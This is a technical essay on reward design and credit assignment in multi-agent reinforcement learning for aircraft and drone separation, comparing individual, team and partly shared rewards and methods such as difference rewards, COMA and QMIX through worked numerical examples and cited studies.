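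Under this rule, an aircraft loses 1 point whether it has lost separation with one aircraft or two. Suppose B is within 3 nautical miles of both A and C, but A and C are further than that from each other. All three receive −1, for a total of −3, whereas giving −1 to both aircraft in each pair that lost separation would total −4. After losing separation with A, B therefore has no immediate incentive in its own reward to stay away from C.

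Aziz and Wei's penalties also depend on a single intruder. One uses the earliest predicted loss of separation and the other uses the nearest aircraft.

### A merge in which both objectives agree

Suppose aircraft A and B are due to reach a merge point at the same time. Each can hold its speed without penalty or slow down for a penalty of 0.1 points. If both do the same thing, they lose separation and each receives a penalty of 1 point. The table gives A's reward first and B's second.

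| | B holds | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | −1, −1 | 0, −0.1 |
| **A slows down** | −0.1, 0 | −1.1, −1.1 |

The outcome in which aircraft A slows down and aircraft B holds is an equilibrium, because A would lose 1 point instead of 0.1 if it held, and B would lose 1.1 points instead of 0 if it slowed down. The reverse is also an equilibrium. In both, the two aircraft's rewards add up to −0.1, compared with −2 if both hold and −2.2 if both slow down. The two pure equilibria are therefore the best outcomes for the team, but the rewards don't determine which aircraft should slow down.

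This merge is an exact potential game. Im, Delahaye and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation*, define this as a game with a function $\Phi$, the potential, that has the following property: whenever one agent changes its action and the others do not, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost. The same definition works for rewards. Here the potential is

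$$\Phi = \sum_{i<j} q_{ij} + \sum_i g(u_i),$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the penalty that each aircraft in a pair receives. It equals −1 if both aircraft hold, −0.1 if one slows down and −1.2 if both do. If A switches from holding to slowing down while B holds, A's reward and $\Phi$ both rise by 0.9.

The formula holds for any number of aircraft that each choose once, simultaneously, and receive mutual penalties. A's choice changes only A's manoeuvre cost and the penalties of pairs that include A, and both $\Phi$ and A's reward count each of these once.

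If aircraft take turns improving their own rewards, every improvement raises $\Phi$. With a finite number of actions this can't go on forever, so the process must end in an equilibrium.

However, the team total differs from $\Phi$ because it counts each pair twice. If an aircraft lost 1.5 points for slowing down instead of 0.1, each would do better to hold and lose 1 point. The total would then be −2, compared with −1.5 if one of them slowed down. Manoeuvre penalties in the published rewards are far smaller than this. In Zongo and colleagues' reward, a drone's penalty for an NMAC is more than 1,000 times its penalty for a change of speed, so the difference between $\Phi$ and the team total affects small adjustments at a distance and has little bearing on whether to avoid an otherwise certain NMAC.

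### A knock-on conflict

Suppose A has to avoid an aircraft crossing ahead. A can slow down, with a penalty of 0.1, or accelerate, with a penalty of 0.3, and either action resolves the conflict. B is following A, and C is about to cross their route just behind B.

If A slows down, B slows down to keep its distance, which puts it in C's way. B and C then lose separation, and each loses 1 point. If A accelerates, B carries on as before and nothing else happens.

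| | A's own reward | Team total |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| A accelerates | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Aircraft A gets a higher individual reward if it slows down, but the team does much better if A accelerates. Slowing down causes a knock-on loss of separation between aircraft B and C, which A's reward does not include. Having all the aircraft use the same neural network does not add this conflict to A's reward.

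A milder version of this problem occurs even when the drones all stay safely apart. If a drone receives a penalty of 0.001 for slowing down and ten drones behind it have to do the same, the team's total penalty is 0.011.

### Why the potential can disappear over time

In the knock-on example, the rewards of A and B for each combination of choices also show why the potential argument may fail once aircraft can react to each other. For simplicity, slowing down carries no penalty for B, and C always holds its speed.

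| | B slows down | B holds | B slows down only if A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | −0.1, −1 | −1.1, −1 | −0.1, −1 |
| **A accelerates** | −0.3, −1 | −0.3, 0 | −0.3, 0 |

If A and B choose at the same moment, only the first two columns are possible. To check for a potential, start with both slowing down and change one choice at a time:

1. A accelerates instead, and its reward changes by −0.2.
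2. B holds instead, and its reward changes by +1.
3. A goes back to slowing down, and its reward changes by −0.8.
4. B goes back to slowing down, and its reward does not change.

The changes add up to zero. They have to in an exact potential game, because $\Phi$ must return to its original value.

If B can first see what A does, the third column becomes possible. Repeating the round trip with the third column in place of the first leaves A's two changes at −0.2 and −0.8. But B's reward no longer rises by 1 in the second step, because B was already holding in response to A's acceleration. The changes now add up to −1, so no potential exists.

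When the aircraft choose simultaneously, A's action has no effect on the pair B and C. If B reacts to A, A's action determines whether that pair loses separation, but A's reward is the same either way. A sequence of decisions can still have a potential in special cases, for example if the aircraft never respond to each other, but that assumption doesn't suit a system meant to make them respond.

### The case for a global cost function

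Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra of TU Delft argue in *Enabling Safe and Efficient Separation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the reward should measure the safety of the traffic as a whole. They observe that an aircraft avoiding a conflict leaves its direct path and takes up more airspace. In dense traffic this can create further conflicts, which lead to further manoeuvres. Beyond some density, avoiding conflicts may make the airspace less safe. They argue that training should favour a policy that disturbs the traffic less if the cost function includes all losses of separation.

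Their earlier experiment only partly supports this argument. Aircraft had to climb or descend through layers of dense traffic, and received a positive reward for reaching the target layer safely and a negative one for a loss of separation. The researchers trained four policies that controlled different combinations of speed, heading and vertical speed. All four reduced losses of separation compared with flying directly to the target layer. Two also limited the increase in conflicts that avoidance manoeuvres cause, although the reward had no term for this.

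Individual rewards can therefore discourage some domino effects. One possible reason is that a manoeuvring aircraft is often involved in the new conflicts it creates, so its reward covers them. The reward does not cover conflicts that arise only among other aircraft. Groot and colleagues conclude that the cost function should address the effect explicitly, and they propose one that combines the number of losses of separation, the number of conflicts, each aircraft's deviation from its planned exit point and time, and the efficiency of its path.

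Badea, Groot and colleagues use a team reward in *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, training on the sum of the rewards of all aircraft in the airspace. They do this because an aircraft can contribute to a loss of separation without being part of it, and a team reward penalises that aircraft too. However, each aircraft's reward then also depends on what all the others do, which makes that reward harder to learn from.

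In this study, counting the penalty for both aircraft in a pair has a large effect on when a climb is worthwhile. Each loss of separation has a penalty of 10, and flying at a second altitude, clear of traffic at the main one, has a penalty of 9 per five-second step. Suppose a climb would avoid one step in loss of separation and the aircraft would return immediately afterwards. Under an individual reward, the climb is worthwhile only if the loss of separation is more than 90 per cent likely. If both aircraft receive the penalty and the team reward adds them up, the threshold falls to 45 per cent. The experiments vary the uncertainty, the number of aircraft observed and the manoeuvres available, but they all use the team reward, so they don't compare it with an individual reward.

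### Partly shared rewards

A designer can also choose something in between. Im and colleagues use a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 to set how much an agent counts the costs of others. Applied to aircraft, the reward would be

$$r_i^{\kappa} = r_i + \kappa \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

This is the individual reward when $\kappa = 0$ and the team reward when $\kappa = 1$. In the knock-on example, A would receive $-0.1 - 2\kappa$ for slowing down and $-0.3$ for accelerating. Accelerating is the better choice for any $\kappa$ above 0.1, so the other aircraft's rewards can have much less weight than A's own and still change its decision.

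If A cannot observe C, the better action also depends on the probability $p$ that C is present. The expected reward for slowing down is $-0.1 - 2\kappa p$, so accelerating is better only if $\kappa p$ is above 0.1. With $p = 0.25$, this requires $\kappa$ above 0.4. With $p$ below 0.1, slowing down is better even under the full team reward. That policy would maximise the expected reward but still cause a loss of separation whenever C was present.

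Im and colleagues study a different problem, in which the agents are airspace sectors that delay departures to avoid having too many aircraft at once. They prove that their game always has a potential when $\kappa = 1$. For smaller values, they prove this only if no single agent's change affects which sectors are overloaded at which times. To guarantee that the process still ends in an equilibrium, they forbid any change that creates a new overload in another sector.

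An equivalent rule for aircraft would forbid manoeuvres that create new conflicts. It would be harder to apply because it would require predicting how other aircraft react. In the knock-on example, A's manoeuvre causes a conflict only through B's reaction.

In tests on a month of flight data from the Brest region in France, a very small $\kappa$ was enough to remove much of the overload and come close to the result of a central optimiser. With $\kappa$ this small, a sector helps another only when doing so does not increase its own overload. The equivalent for aircraft would be choosing the less disruptive of two manoeuvres that give the ownship the same reward. This would not be enough in the knock-on example, where A has to give up 0.2 points.

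### Experiments with individual and team rewards

The argument for a team reward in aircraft separation rests more on examples like these than on measurements. Several studies have compared individual and team rewards for drones or aircraft, but on tasks other than separation, and their results differ.

In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), drones that had to complete tasks across a grid did better with individual rewards than with a shared one at all five task densities. The study's explanation is that a shared reward makes it unclear whether a particular drone has contributed, especially when there are many drones. The gap was smaller where rewards were easy to obtain.

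*Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found that drones learned faster and performed better when each was rewarded for its own contribution to the team's result than when all were rewarded for the team's result. The advantage was greater with four drones than with two. Because each drone's contribution still depends on the team's result, the study compares ways to learn a shared objective and doesn't show that drones should ignore their effects on others.

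Two studies of simulated air combat had conflicting results on sharing rewards between agents. In one of them, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an individual reward gave the best results in evaluation and a partly shared reward gave the worst. During training, one of the two aircraft types had received higher rewards with sharing, while the other had received lower ones. These training rewards are hard to compare because changing the reward also changes what the score measures, so a fair test has to evaluate every policy on the same objective.

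*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) uses a reward summed over the team. In preliminary tests with individual rewards, aircraft had pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. The researchers describe these tests as qualitative, not a controlled comparison, so they are weaker evidence than the evaluation in the 2025 study.

The results may differ because individual rewards leave out more of the shared objective in some tasks than in others. If each drone completes its own tasks, individual rewards cover most of the shared objective and are easier to learn from, but they may omit an essential part of it if success depends on holding a formation.

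Aircraft separation probably falls between these cases, depending on the traffic. Individual rewards work well for isolated encounters, but knock-on conflicts should become more common as traffic gets denser. A useful experiment would be to train the same network on the same traffic with $\kappa$ at 0, 1 and several values in between, then compare total losses of separation at increasing densities.

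### Choosing the weights

The weights in an individual or shared reward determine how safety is weighed against efficiency. In Sharifi and colleagues' study, a drone loses 0.0001 points for each three-second step, so it loses 0.002 for a minute of delay. It loses 1.1 points for an NMAC, including the missed arrival bonus. Ignoring discounting, saving a minute would increase a drone's own expected return if it raised the drone's probability of an NMAC by less than about 1 in 550. The limit for the team's total return is about 1 in 1,100, because the other drone also loses 1.1 points. Sharifi and colleagues do not present these figures as acceptable risks, but they follow from the study's coefficients.

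The trained policies reflect the small penalty for delay. When the two fleets had different performance limits, drones with learned policies had 0.22 NMACs per episode and an average flight time of 8.1 minutes, compared with 0.77 NMACs and 6.5 minutes for drones following hand-written rules. With these coefficients, the extra time lowers each drone's reward by about 0.003 points and the reduction in NMACs raises it by about 0.06, so the reward strongly favours the slower, safer policies.

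Brittain and colleagues introduced a penalty for speed changes because their earlier rewards had kept aircraft apart without discouraging unnecessary ones. They advise making this penalty, which was 0.001 in their study, much smaller than the coefficient of 0.1 in the distance penalty. With the earlier study's coefficients, the distance penalty is at most 0.085. A speed change penalised by 0.1 could therefore increase the total reward only by reducing the distance penalty over several 12-second steps or by preventing a loss of separation.

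According to Groot and colleagues, a shorter path should never take priority over preventing a loss of separation. A weighted sum cannot guarantee this, because a large enough saving will always outweigh a small enough risk. A higher penalty only reduces the risk that a given saving can outweigh. If Sharifi and colleagues raised their NMAC penalty from 1 to 100, the acceptable risk in exchange for saving a minute would fall from 1 in 550 to about 1 in 50,000. Delay would then have even less influence on the policy, and flights could become slower.

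The reward weights determine which policy is best, but training may produce a different one. Aziz and Wei trained all their transformers on the same reward, yet the three-layer version had about 18 times as many near mid-air collisions as the one-layer version and kept aircraft near their desired speed only slightly more of the time.

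## Credit assignment: which aircraft's action caused the outcome

Credit assignment means working out how much one aircraft's action contributed to a joint outcome. With twenty aircraft in a sector, many actions precede every loss of separation, and most do not contribute to it. The gradient of the shared objective shows which returns should influence each action.

### The gradient of the shared objective

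Suppose all aircraft use one network with weights $\theta$, and let $J$ be the expected sum of their returns, ignoring discounting. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its starting state and of every transition, observation and action in it. Only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{episode}) = \sum_t \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid o_t^i),$$

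where $o_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the observation and action of aircraft $i$ at time $t$. The gradient of $J$ is the expected value of this sum multiplied by the total return of the episode. Rewards that came before an action can't depend on it, so they drop out on average. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid o_t^i) \sum_j G_t^j\right],$$

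where $G_t^j$ is the return of aircraft $j$ from time $t$ onwards. The last sum covers every aircraft, whichever one acted. If A slows down, the returns of A, B, C and all the others should influence how likely A is to slow down next time. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, give the equivalent formula for agents with a common reward.

Pooled training on individual rewards follows a different direction:

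$$g_\text{own} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)\, G_t^i\right].$$

This expression also sums over all aircraft, but it weights each action only by the return of the aircraft that took it. It omits the cross terms, which link the action of aircraft $i$ to the return of another aircraft $j$. With 20 aircraft, the full gradient contains 400 action-return pairs at each time step, and pooled training uses 20 of them.

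Most of the other 380 terms are zero on average, because most aircraft don't affect each other. A cross term matters only if aircraft $i$'s action changes aircraft $j$'s expected return. When two aircraft meet in isolation and receive the same separation penalty, the cross term repeats the separation effect already included in the acting aircraft's own return. Leaving it out halves the weight of separation relative to the manoeuvring penalty.

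### What a shared network learns from individual rewards

Brittain and colleagues state that sharing one network among all aircraft lets them train a model that improves the joint expected return, which encourages cooperation. They also apply rewards locally, so two aircraft that lose separation are both penalised and the rest are not. With such rewards, the claim does not hold in general, because sharing a network adds up the gradients of all the aircraft, but each gradient still includes only that aircraft's own return.

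Let $\hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected return of a randomly chosen agent that uses policy $\pi_1$ while all the others use $\pi_2$. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* that the pooled gradient is the gradient of $\hat V$ with respect to $\pi_1$ only, evaluated where the two policies are equal. Each update therefore improves one agent's own return as if the others kept the old policy, although they all receive the new one. The natural end point is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, which need not be the best policy for the team.

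The merge game, in which slowing down costs 0.1 points and a loss of separation costs each aircraft 1 point, shows the difference. Suppose both aircraft have identical observations, so the shared network gives them the same probability of slowing down. To separate the two effects, let one aircraft slow down with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. The expected reward of the aircraft with probability $p$ is

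$$V(p, q) = -0.1p - pq - (1-p)(1-q).$$

Raising $p$ changes this aircraft's own expected reward at a rate of $0.9 - 2q$. With $q = p$, pooled training stops changing the policy when $0.9 - 2p = 0$, which gives $p = 0.45$. But raising $p$ also changes the other aircraft's expected reward, at a rate of $1 - 2q$. Adding this cross term to the first rate, again with $q = p$, gives $1.9 - 4p$, which is zero at $p = 0.475$.

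| Probability of slowing down | Effect on own reward | Cross term | Effect on team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 0.45 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.475 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

The difference arises entirely because the team total gives separation twice the weight that each individual reward does. If each aircraft's penalty were 2 points instead of 1, pooled training on individual rewards would also settle at 0.475.

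In this game, the claim of Brittain and colleagues is correct for most starting points. When each aircraft's probability of slowing down is below 0.45 or above 0.475, a small step that improves an aircraft's own reward also improves the total. Between these values, such a step makes the total worse, but only slightly, since the expected total is −1.1000 at 0.45 and −1.0975 at 0.475. Both are far below the −0.1 the aircraft would get if exactly one slowed down, which a shared network can arrange reliably only if their observations differ.

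Vadori and colleagues prove that training converges if policies can be ranked by a kind of skill, so that any policy that is a better reply to the current one also ranks higher. The merge game has no such ranking, because slowing down is the better reply when everyone holds, and holding is the better reply when everyone slows down. Small updates still lead to 0.45, but if every update jumped to the best reply, the aircraft would alternate between all holding and all slowing down. PPO's clipping makes such jumps less likely.

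Missing cross terms have a much larger effect in the knock-on example, where A avoids one aircraft by slowing down but causes a loss of separation between B and C. Slowing down instead of accelerating raises A's reward by 0.2 points and lowers the combined reward of B and C by 2. Pooled training on individual rewards therefore makes A more likely to slow down, while the full gradient makes it less likely.

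Almost every aircraft kept its separation in the 2020 sector tests, so including the cross terms could have improved the results only slightly. This is evidence that individual rewards were sufficient for those sectors, but it does not show that training followed the gradient of the joint return. The tests did not include a network trained on a team reward.

### Aircraft that gain nothing when others land

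Van der Hoff's TU Delft thesis, *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Air Traffic Control* (2020), may contain a case of missing cross terms in simulated air traffic. Van der Hoff trained 25 aircraft at a time to reach seven runways in the Netherlands by changing heading. Each aircraft received 1 point for reaching its runway, −1 for coming within 5 nautical miles of another aircraft and −0.5 for straying more than 180 nautical miles from its runway.

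The policy worked in light traffic. Aircraft formed lanes, and when two approached the same runway, one circled while the other landed. In heavier traffic, aircraft heading for one of the Amsterdam runways got stuck in a growing spiral, where many of the losses of separation occurred. Van der Hoff attributes the lack of coordination partly to the rewards. Aircraft shared the penalty for a loss of separation, but an aircraft that made way for another to land received no reward for that landing, even though it freed space for the next arrival.

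The thesis doesn't isolate this cause. The aircraft also had no memory, could not change speed and did not know each other's planned paths, any of which could have produced the spiral. The training set-up does illustrate a common source of confusion, because it combined individual rewards with a centralised critic that received the actions of neighbouring aircraft. The extra information can help the critic predict an aircraft's own return, but it doesn't add other aircraft's returns to the gradient.

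### The noise in a team reward

Training every aircraft on the total reward restores all the cross terms. It also adds the returns of aircraft that an action could not have affected. Their contribution is zero on average, but not in any particular episode. If aircraft A makes a good choice while two distant aircraft lose separation, the total falls and A's choice looks bad.

If the returns of $N$ aircraft are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their total has variance $N\sigma^2$. Suppose two actions of aircraft A differ in effect by 0.2 points, and each aircraft's return has a standard deviation of 1. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes 200 trials of each action if training uses A's own return, but 4,000 if it uses the total for 20 aircraft. If the returns tend to rise and fall together, the variance of the total is larger, up to $N^2\sigma^2$ when they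 are identical.

A critic can remove the part of this variation that is predictable from the current state, but not the effect of actions that other aircraft then take at random to explore. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) identifies this as the reason an ordinary critic gives noisy gradients when there are many agents.

Kuba and colleagues derive an upper bound on the extra variance that arises when a critic uses the actual actions of all agents instead of averaging over the other agents' possible actions. The bound grows linearly with the number of agents and with the square of the effect that their exploration can have on the return. The extra variance should therefore shrink as policies become less random, but it is greatest early in training, when aircraft still have the most to learn.

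### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened if one aircraft had acted differently. For aircraft $i$, it is

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i),$$

where $G(a)$ is the team's return after the joint action $a$, and $G(a_{-i}, c_i)$ is its return if $i$ takes a default action $c_i$ instead. The computation has four steps:

1. Run the simulation and record the team's return.
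2. Go back to the moment when aircraft $i$ acted and substitute the default action.
3. Run the simulation again from there and record the new return.
4. Subtract the second return from the first.

In the knock-on example, with accelerating as the default, A's difference reward is $-2.1 - (-0.3) = -1.8$ for slowing down and 0 for accelerating. If distant aircraft lose another 5 points in both simulations, those points cancel. The second term does not depend on A's actual action, so any change in that action that improves $D_i$ also improves the team's return.

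The choice of default doesn't affect which action is better. Suppose the default is to hold speed, which would cause A and the aircraft crossing ahead to lose separation, for a total of −2. Slowing down then gives A −0.1 and accelerating gives it +1.7, so the gap is still 1.8. Foerster and colleagues note that a suitable default can be hard to choose. The choice still matters in practice because less of the two returns cancels out when the default changes the traffic greatly.

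A more serious difficulty is deciding how the other aircraft behave in the second simulation. In the knock-on example, B slowed down because A did. If the second simulation replays B's recorded action, B slows down even though A now accelerates, and B still loses separation with C. The total is then −2.3 and A's difference reward for slowing down is $-2.1 - (-2.3) = +0.2$, which favours the wrong manoeuvre. The second simulation therefore has to let the other aircraft respond to A's new action. Comparing only the rewards in the step when A acts also fails to attribute the knock-on loss of separation to A, because that loss happens later.

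Letting all the aircraft react to a changed action takes a lot of computation. An episode with 20 aircraft and 360 steps contains 7,200 decisions, and each would need its own second simulation, running for half an episode on average. Both simulations should use the same random wind and arrivals, because otherwise the difference between them would include the effect of chance.

### Difference rewards in air traffic flow

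The early evidence for difference rewards in aviation comes from managing congestion. *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) used NASA's traffic simulator FACET. Each agent was a fix, a fixed location that flight plans pass through, rather than an aircraft. It learned how many miles apart to space the aircraft passing through it. Larger gaps reduced congestion downstream but caused delays upstream.

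The study left out separation assurance because of its strict rules and safety concerns. Each fix set a spacing to control the flow of traffic, and the simulation assumed that aircraft would keep a safe distance whatever the spacing. The team's score combined penalties for delay and for exceeding sector capacity.

Calculating an exact difference reward for 20 fixes took 21 traffic computations per episode, one for the actual outcome and one for each fix, so Tumer and Agogino also tested two estimates of the reward. Each fix kept a table of the average number of aircraft in a sector after each of its own choices. For example, if a sector contains 22 aircraft, and the average is 20 when the fix makes this choice and 24 over all its choices, the estimated number without the choice is $22 - 20 + 24 = 26$. If the sector's capacity is 23, the fix receives credit for preventing congestion.

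The table gives results for 300 aircraft, 20 fixes and two points of congestion, averaged over 30 trials. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training signal | Traffic computations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimated difference reward, average over all choices | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Estimated difference reward, average for a default choice | 2,100 | −234.4 |
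| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Team reward | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Best of randomly generated policies | 2,100 | −639.0 |

With equal computation, the better estimate reduced the penalty by 44 per cent compared with the team reward. It also beat the exact difference reward, which allowed only 100 learning steps instead of 2,100. The methods ranked similarly with 50 fixes.

These results show how much noise a team reward can add with only 20 agents, but the method transfers poorly to aircraft separation. The estimates assume that agents act without observing each other's choices and that their effects on traffic counts are additive. Aircraft that avoid each other violate both assumptions. *A Deep Ensemble Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Air Traffic Control* also criticises the earlier work for ignoring how one state leads to the next. Each fix learned from an immediate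 score for the episode, so the study did not have to trace an outcome back through a series of decisions.

### Counterfactual baselines

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, replaces the second simulation with a learned critic. During training, the critic $Q(s, a)$ estimates the team's expected return from the full state $s$ and the joint action $a$. The advantage of aircraft $i$ is

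$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')).$$

The second term is the counterfactual baseline. It keeps the other aircraft's current actions fixed and averages over the actions aircraft $i$ could have taken, weighted by their probabilities under its policy, so no one has to choose a default action.

If A slows down half the time in the knock-on example, its baseline is $0.5 \times (-2.1) + 0.5 \times (-0.3) = -1.2$. Slowing down then has an advantage of −0.9, and accelerating has one of +0.9. COMA fixes B's action only in the current step. An accurate critic includes B's later reaction in its estimate of the return, so COMA can handle a knock-on conflict that develops over time.

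Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the action of aircraft $i$,

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, b = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. COMA therefore keeps the cross terms of the team reward while removing some of its noise.

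The critic takes the other aircraft's actions as inputs and gives one value for each action available to aircraft $i$, so the number of outputs doesn't grow with the number of aircraft. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes how all agents can share one critic if its input also identifies the agent being evaluated. In a sector that aircraft enter and leave, the critic would also need an encoder, such as an attention layer, that accepts a varying number of aircraft.

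The main weakness is that the critic must estimate small differences accurately. In the knock-on example, it must detect the 1.8-point change that A's choice makes to the team's return, even if the rest of the traffic causes that return to vary by much more. It cannot learn to do this until training has produced enough such conflicts. Until then, the baseline may assign credit incorrectly, whereas a second simulation would show the conflict directly.

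Kuba and colleagues show that COMA also leaves in the noise from an aircraft's own exploration. If A slows down 90 per cent of the time, its baseline is −1.92. The update to the network output that raises the probability of slowing down is then $0.1 \times (-0.18) = -0.018$ when A slows down and $-0.9 \times 1.62 = -1.458$ when it accelerates. Both updates make slowing down less likely, but the second is 81 times as large as the first. A baseline of −0.48 would make both updates −0.162.

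Kuba and colleagues derive the baseline that minimises this variance in general, and a version suited to neural networks. Adding such a baseline to COMA and a multi-agent version of PPO made training more stable and improved results in the video game StarCraft II and in simulated robot control. These tests don't show how much it would help with aircraft, where the most informative events are rare.

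### A test with four drones

In StarCraft battles, COMA performed better on average than other methods that train a policy with a critic. A later test applied it to drones. Westheider, Rückin and Popović (2023), in *Multi-UAV Adaptive Path Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained four drones to map areas of interest on a 50-by-50-metre field, taking 15 measurements per mission. All four received the same reward for reducing uncertainty in the map. The researchers compared COMA with three variants over 50 missions:

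- One variant replaced the counterfactual baseline with the expected return of the current state, so a drone could receive credit for other drones' good choices.
- Another removed the other drones' actions from the critic's input.
- A third used a critic with only one drone's local information.

COMA reduced uncertainty fastest and produced the most accurate maps. Its advantage appeared mainly late in the missions, when the drones had explored most of the field and had to avoid repeating each other's work. The study presents this comparison only as curves.

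The study does compare COMA with planning methods that involve no learning. With four drones, COMA left an uncertainty of 0.284 at the end of a mission, compared with 0.518 for drones that each chose the most informative next measurement and 0.605 for a fixed sweep pattern. These differences combine the effects of learning and credit assignment. With eight drones, the same trained policy still left less uncertainty, but its accuracy score of 0.82 was below the 0.86 of the drones choosing the most informative measurement.

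In mapping, as in separation, the value of one drone's action depends on where the others go. However, the drones received a reward after every measurement, and the simulation prevented two of them from occupying the same horizontal position. The experiment is therefore evidence that counterfactual credit helps drones divide up work, but it provides little evidence about learning from rare collisions.

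### Dividing up the team's value

Value decomposition lets training split the team's expected return into one part per aircraft. The simplest method, value decomposition networks (VDN), assumes that the parts add up:

$$Q_\text{team}(h, a) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Training compares the sum of the $Q_i$ values with the team's observed return and adjusts every $Q_i$ to reduce the error. In flight, each aircraft chooses the action with the highest $Q_i$, and together these choices maximise the sum. If A's observation reveals the risk of a knock-on conflict, training can adjust A's $Q_i$ to reflect that slowing down lowers the team's return by 1.8 points.

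An additive formula can't represent the merge game. The table compares the true totals with the closest additive fit, assuming both aircraft try each action equally often.

| Joint action | True total | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| One holds, one slows down | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Both slow down | −2.2 | −1.2 |

The fit makes holding look 0.1 points better for each aircraft, whatever the other does. Both therefore hold and lose separation.

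QMIX, a more flexible method, combines the parts with a neural network whose weights depend on the full state. It requires only that the team's value never falls when one aircraft's part rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_\text{team}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0.$$

Each aircraft can then still choose its action separately, but its ranking of its own actions can't depend on what the others choose at that moment. The merge game requires that dependence, since slowing down is right for A only if B holds. QMIX can still select the right joint action if the observations distinguish the aircraft, for example by showing which is ahead, but its values for some other joint actions will be wrong.

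Rare rewards are another difficulty. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, cite earlier work in which QMIX performed poorly when rewards were infrequent. In aircraft separation, a team reward that only counted near mid-air collisions would have this problem. Distance penalties would reduce the problem because they provide feedback before aircraft lose separation.

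### Limiting credit to aircraft that interact

Training can also weight each action by the returns of only those aircraft it might affect. The sum $\sum_j G_t^j$ in the full gradient then becomes $\sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}_i} G_t^j$, where $\mathcal{C}_i$ is this group for aircraft $i$, including $i$ itself. If the returns are independent, a group of three aircraft instead of 20 would add 15 per cent as much variance. The expected gradient stays the same if the action does not affect the aircraft left out.

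In the knock-on example, a group of A and B, without C, is enough to favour accelerating. Slowing down gives the group $-0.1 - 1 = -1.1$, compared with −0.3 for accelerating. If the group also leaves out B, only A's own reward counts and slowing down looks better.

A group based on current distance can fail because B and C may be too far away when A acts. Including every aircraft that A could affect through a chain of reactions would solve this, but in dense traffic the group might soon contain most of the aircraft in the sector. The training program also has to choose the group without using the consequences of A's action. If it included C only when B later came close to C, C's unrelated penalties would count against A slowing down but not against A accelerating.

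To manage congestion, Curran, Agogino and Tumer combine difference rewards with dividing the agents into groups in *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*. Lin and colleagues describe partial reward decoupling, a more flexible approach from 2024 that uses attention to identify irrelevant agents and remove their contributions. For aircraft, high attention would not prove influence. An aircraft may attend closely to an intruder that its own manoeuvre can't affect, and not at all to a distant aircraft that will end up in a knock-on conflict.

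### Credit from a language model

Lin and colleagues use a large language model to create individual rewards from a description of the team's goal. The model compares the situations before and after an action from one agent's perspective. It judges whether the action helped the team, assuming that the agent's teammates will act as well as possible. From many such comparisons, training learns a score $\sigma_i$ for each observation, and the agent's reward is the change in that score:

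$$r_i = \sigma_i(o_i') - \sigma_i(o_i).$$

If the language model ranks two situations inconsistently, their scores move closer together and the reward shrinks towards zero. In grid worlds and a game in which pistons move a ball, agents trained this way learned faster and achieved higher returns than agents trained with existing methods. The method also worked with smaller language models, which made more ranking errors.

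The reward would need changes before it could train aircraft to stay apart. Because it measures changes in a score, a later improvement can cancel an earlier decline. Suppose the score falls by 1 when two aircraft lose separation and rises by 1 when they regain it ten steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the net penalty is only $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.1, so the original separation penalty would have to remain part of the reward. Comparing the situations just before and after A slows down may also miss a conflict between B and C a minute later.

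### Two aircraft and one conflict

Recent aircraft separation systems have not generally adopted these methods. Sharifi et al. and Zongo et al., for example, still train on individual rewards. Zongo et al. acknowledge that an aircraft's advantage estimate "cannot separate its own contribution" from that of the other aircraft in the conflict.

This problem arises even with only two aircraft. In the merge game, if each aircraft slows down with probability 0.45, A's expected reward is −0.55. If A holds, it receives 0 when B slows down, an advantage of +0.55, and −1 when B also holds, an advantage of −0.45. The same action by A, based on the same observation, becomes more likely in one case and less likely in the other because of what B did. Averaging over many encounters removes this noise but requires more training.

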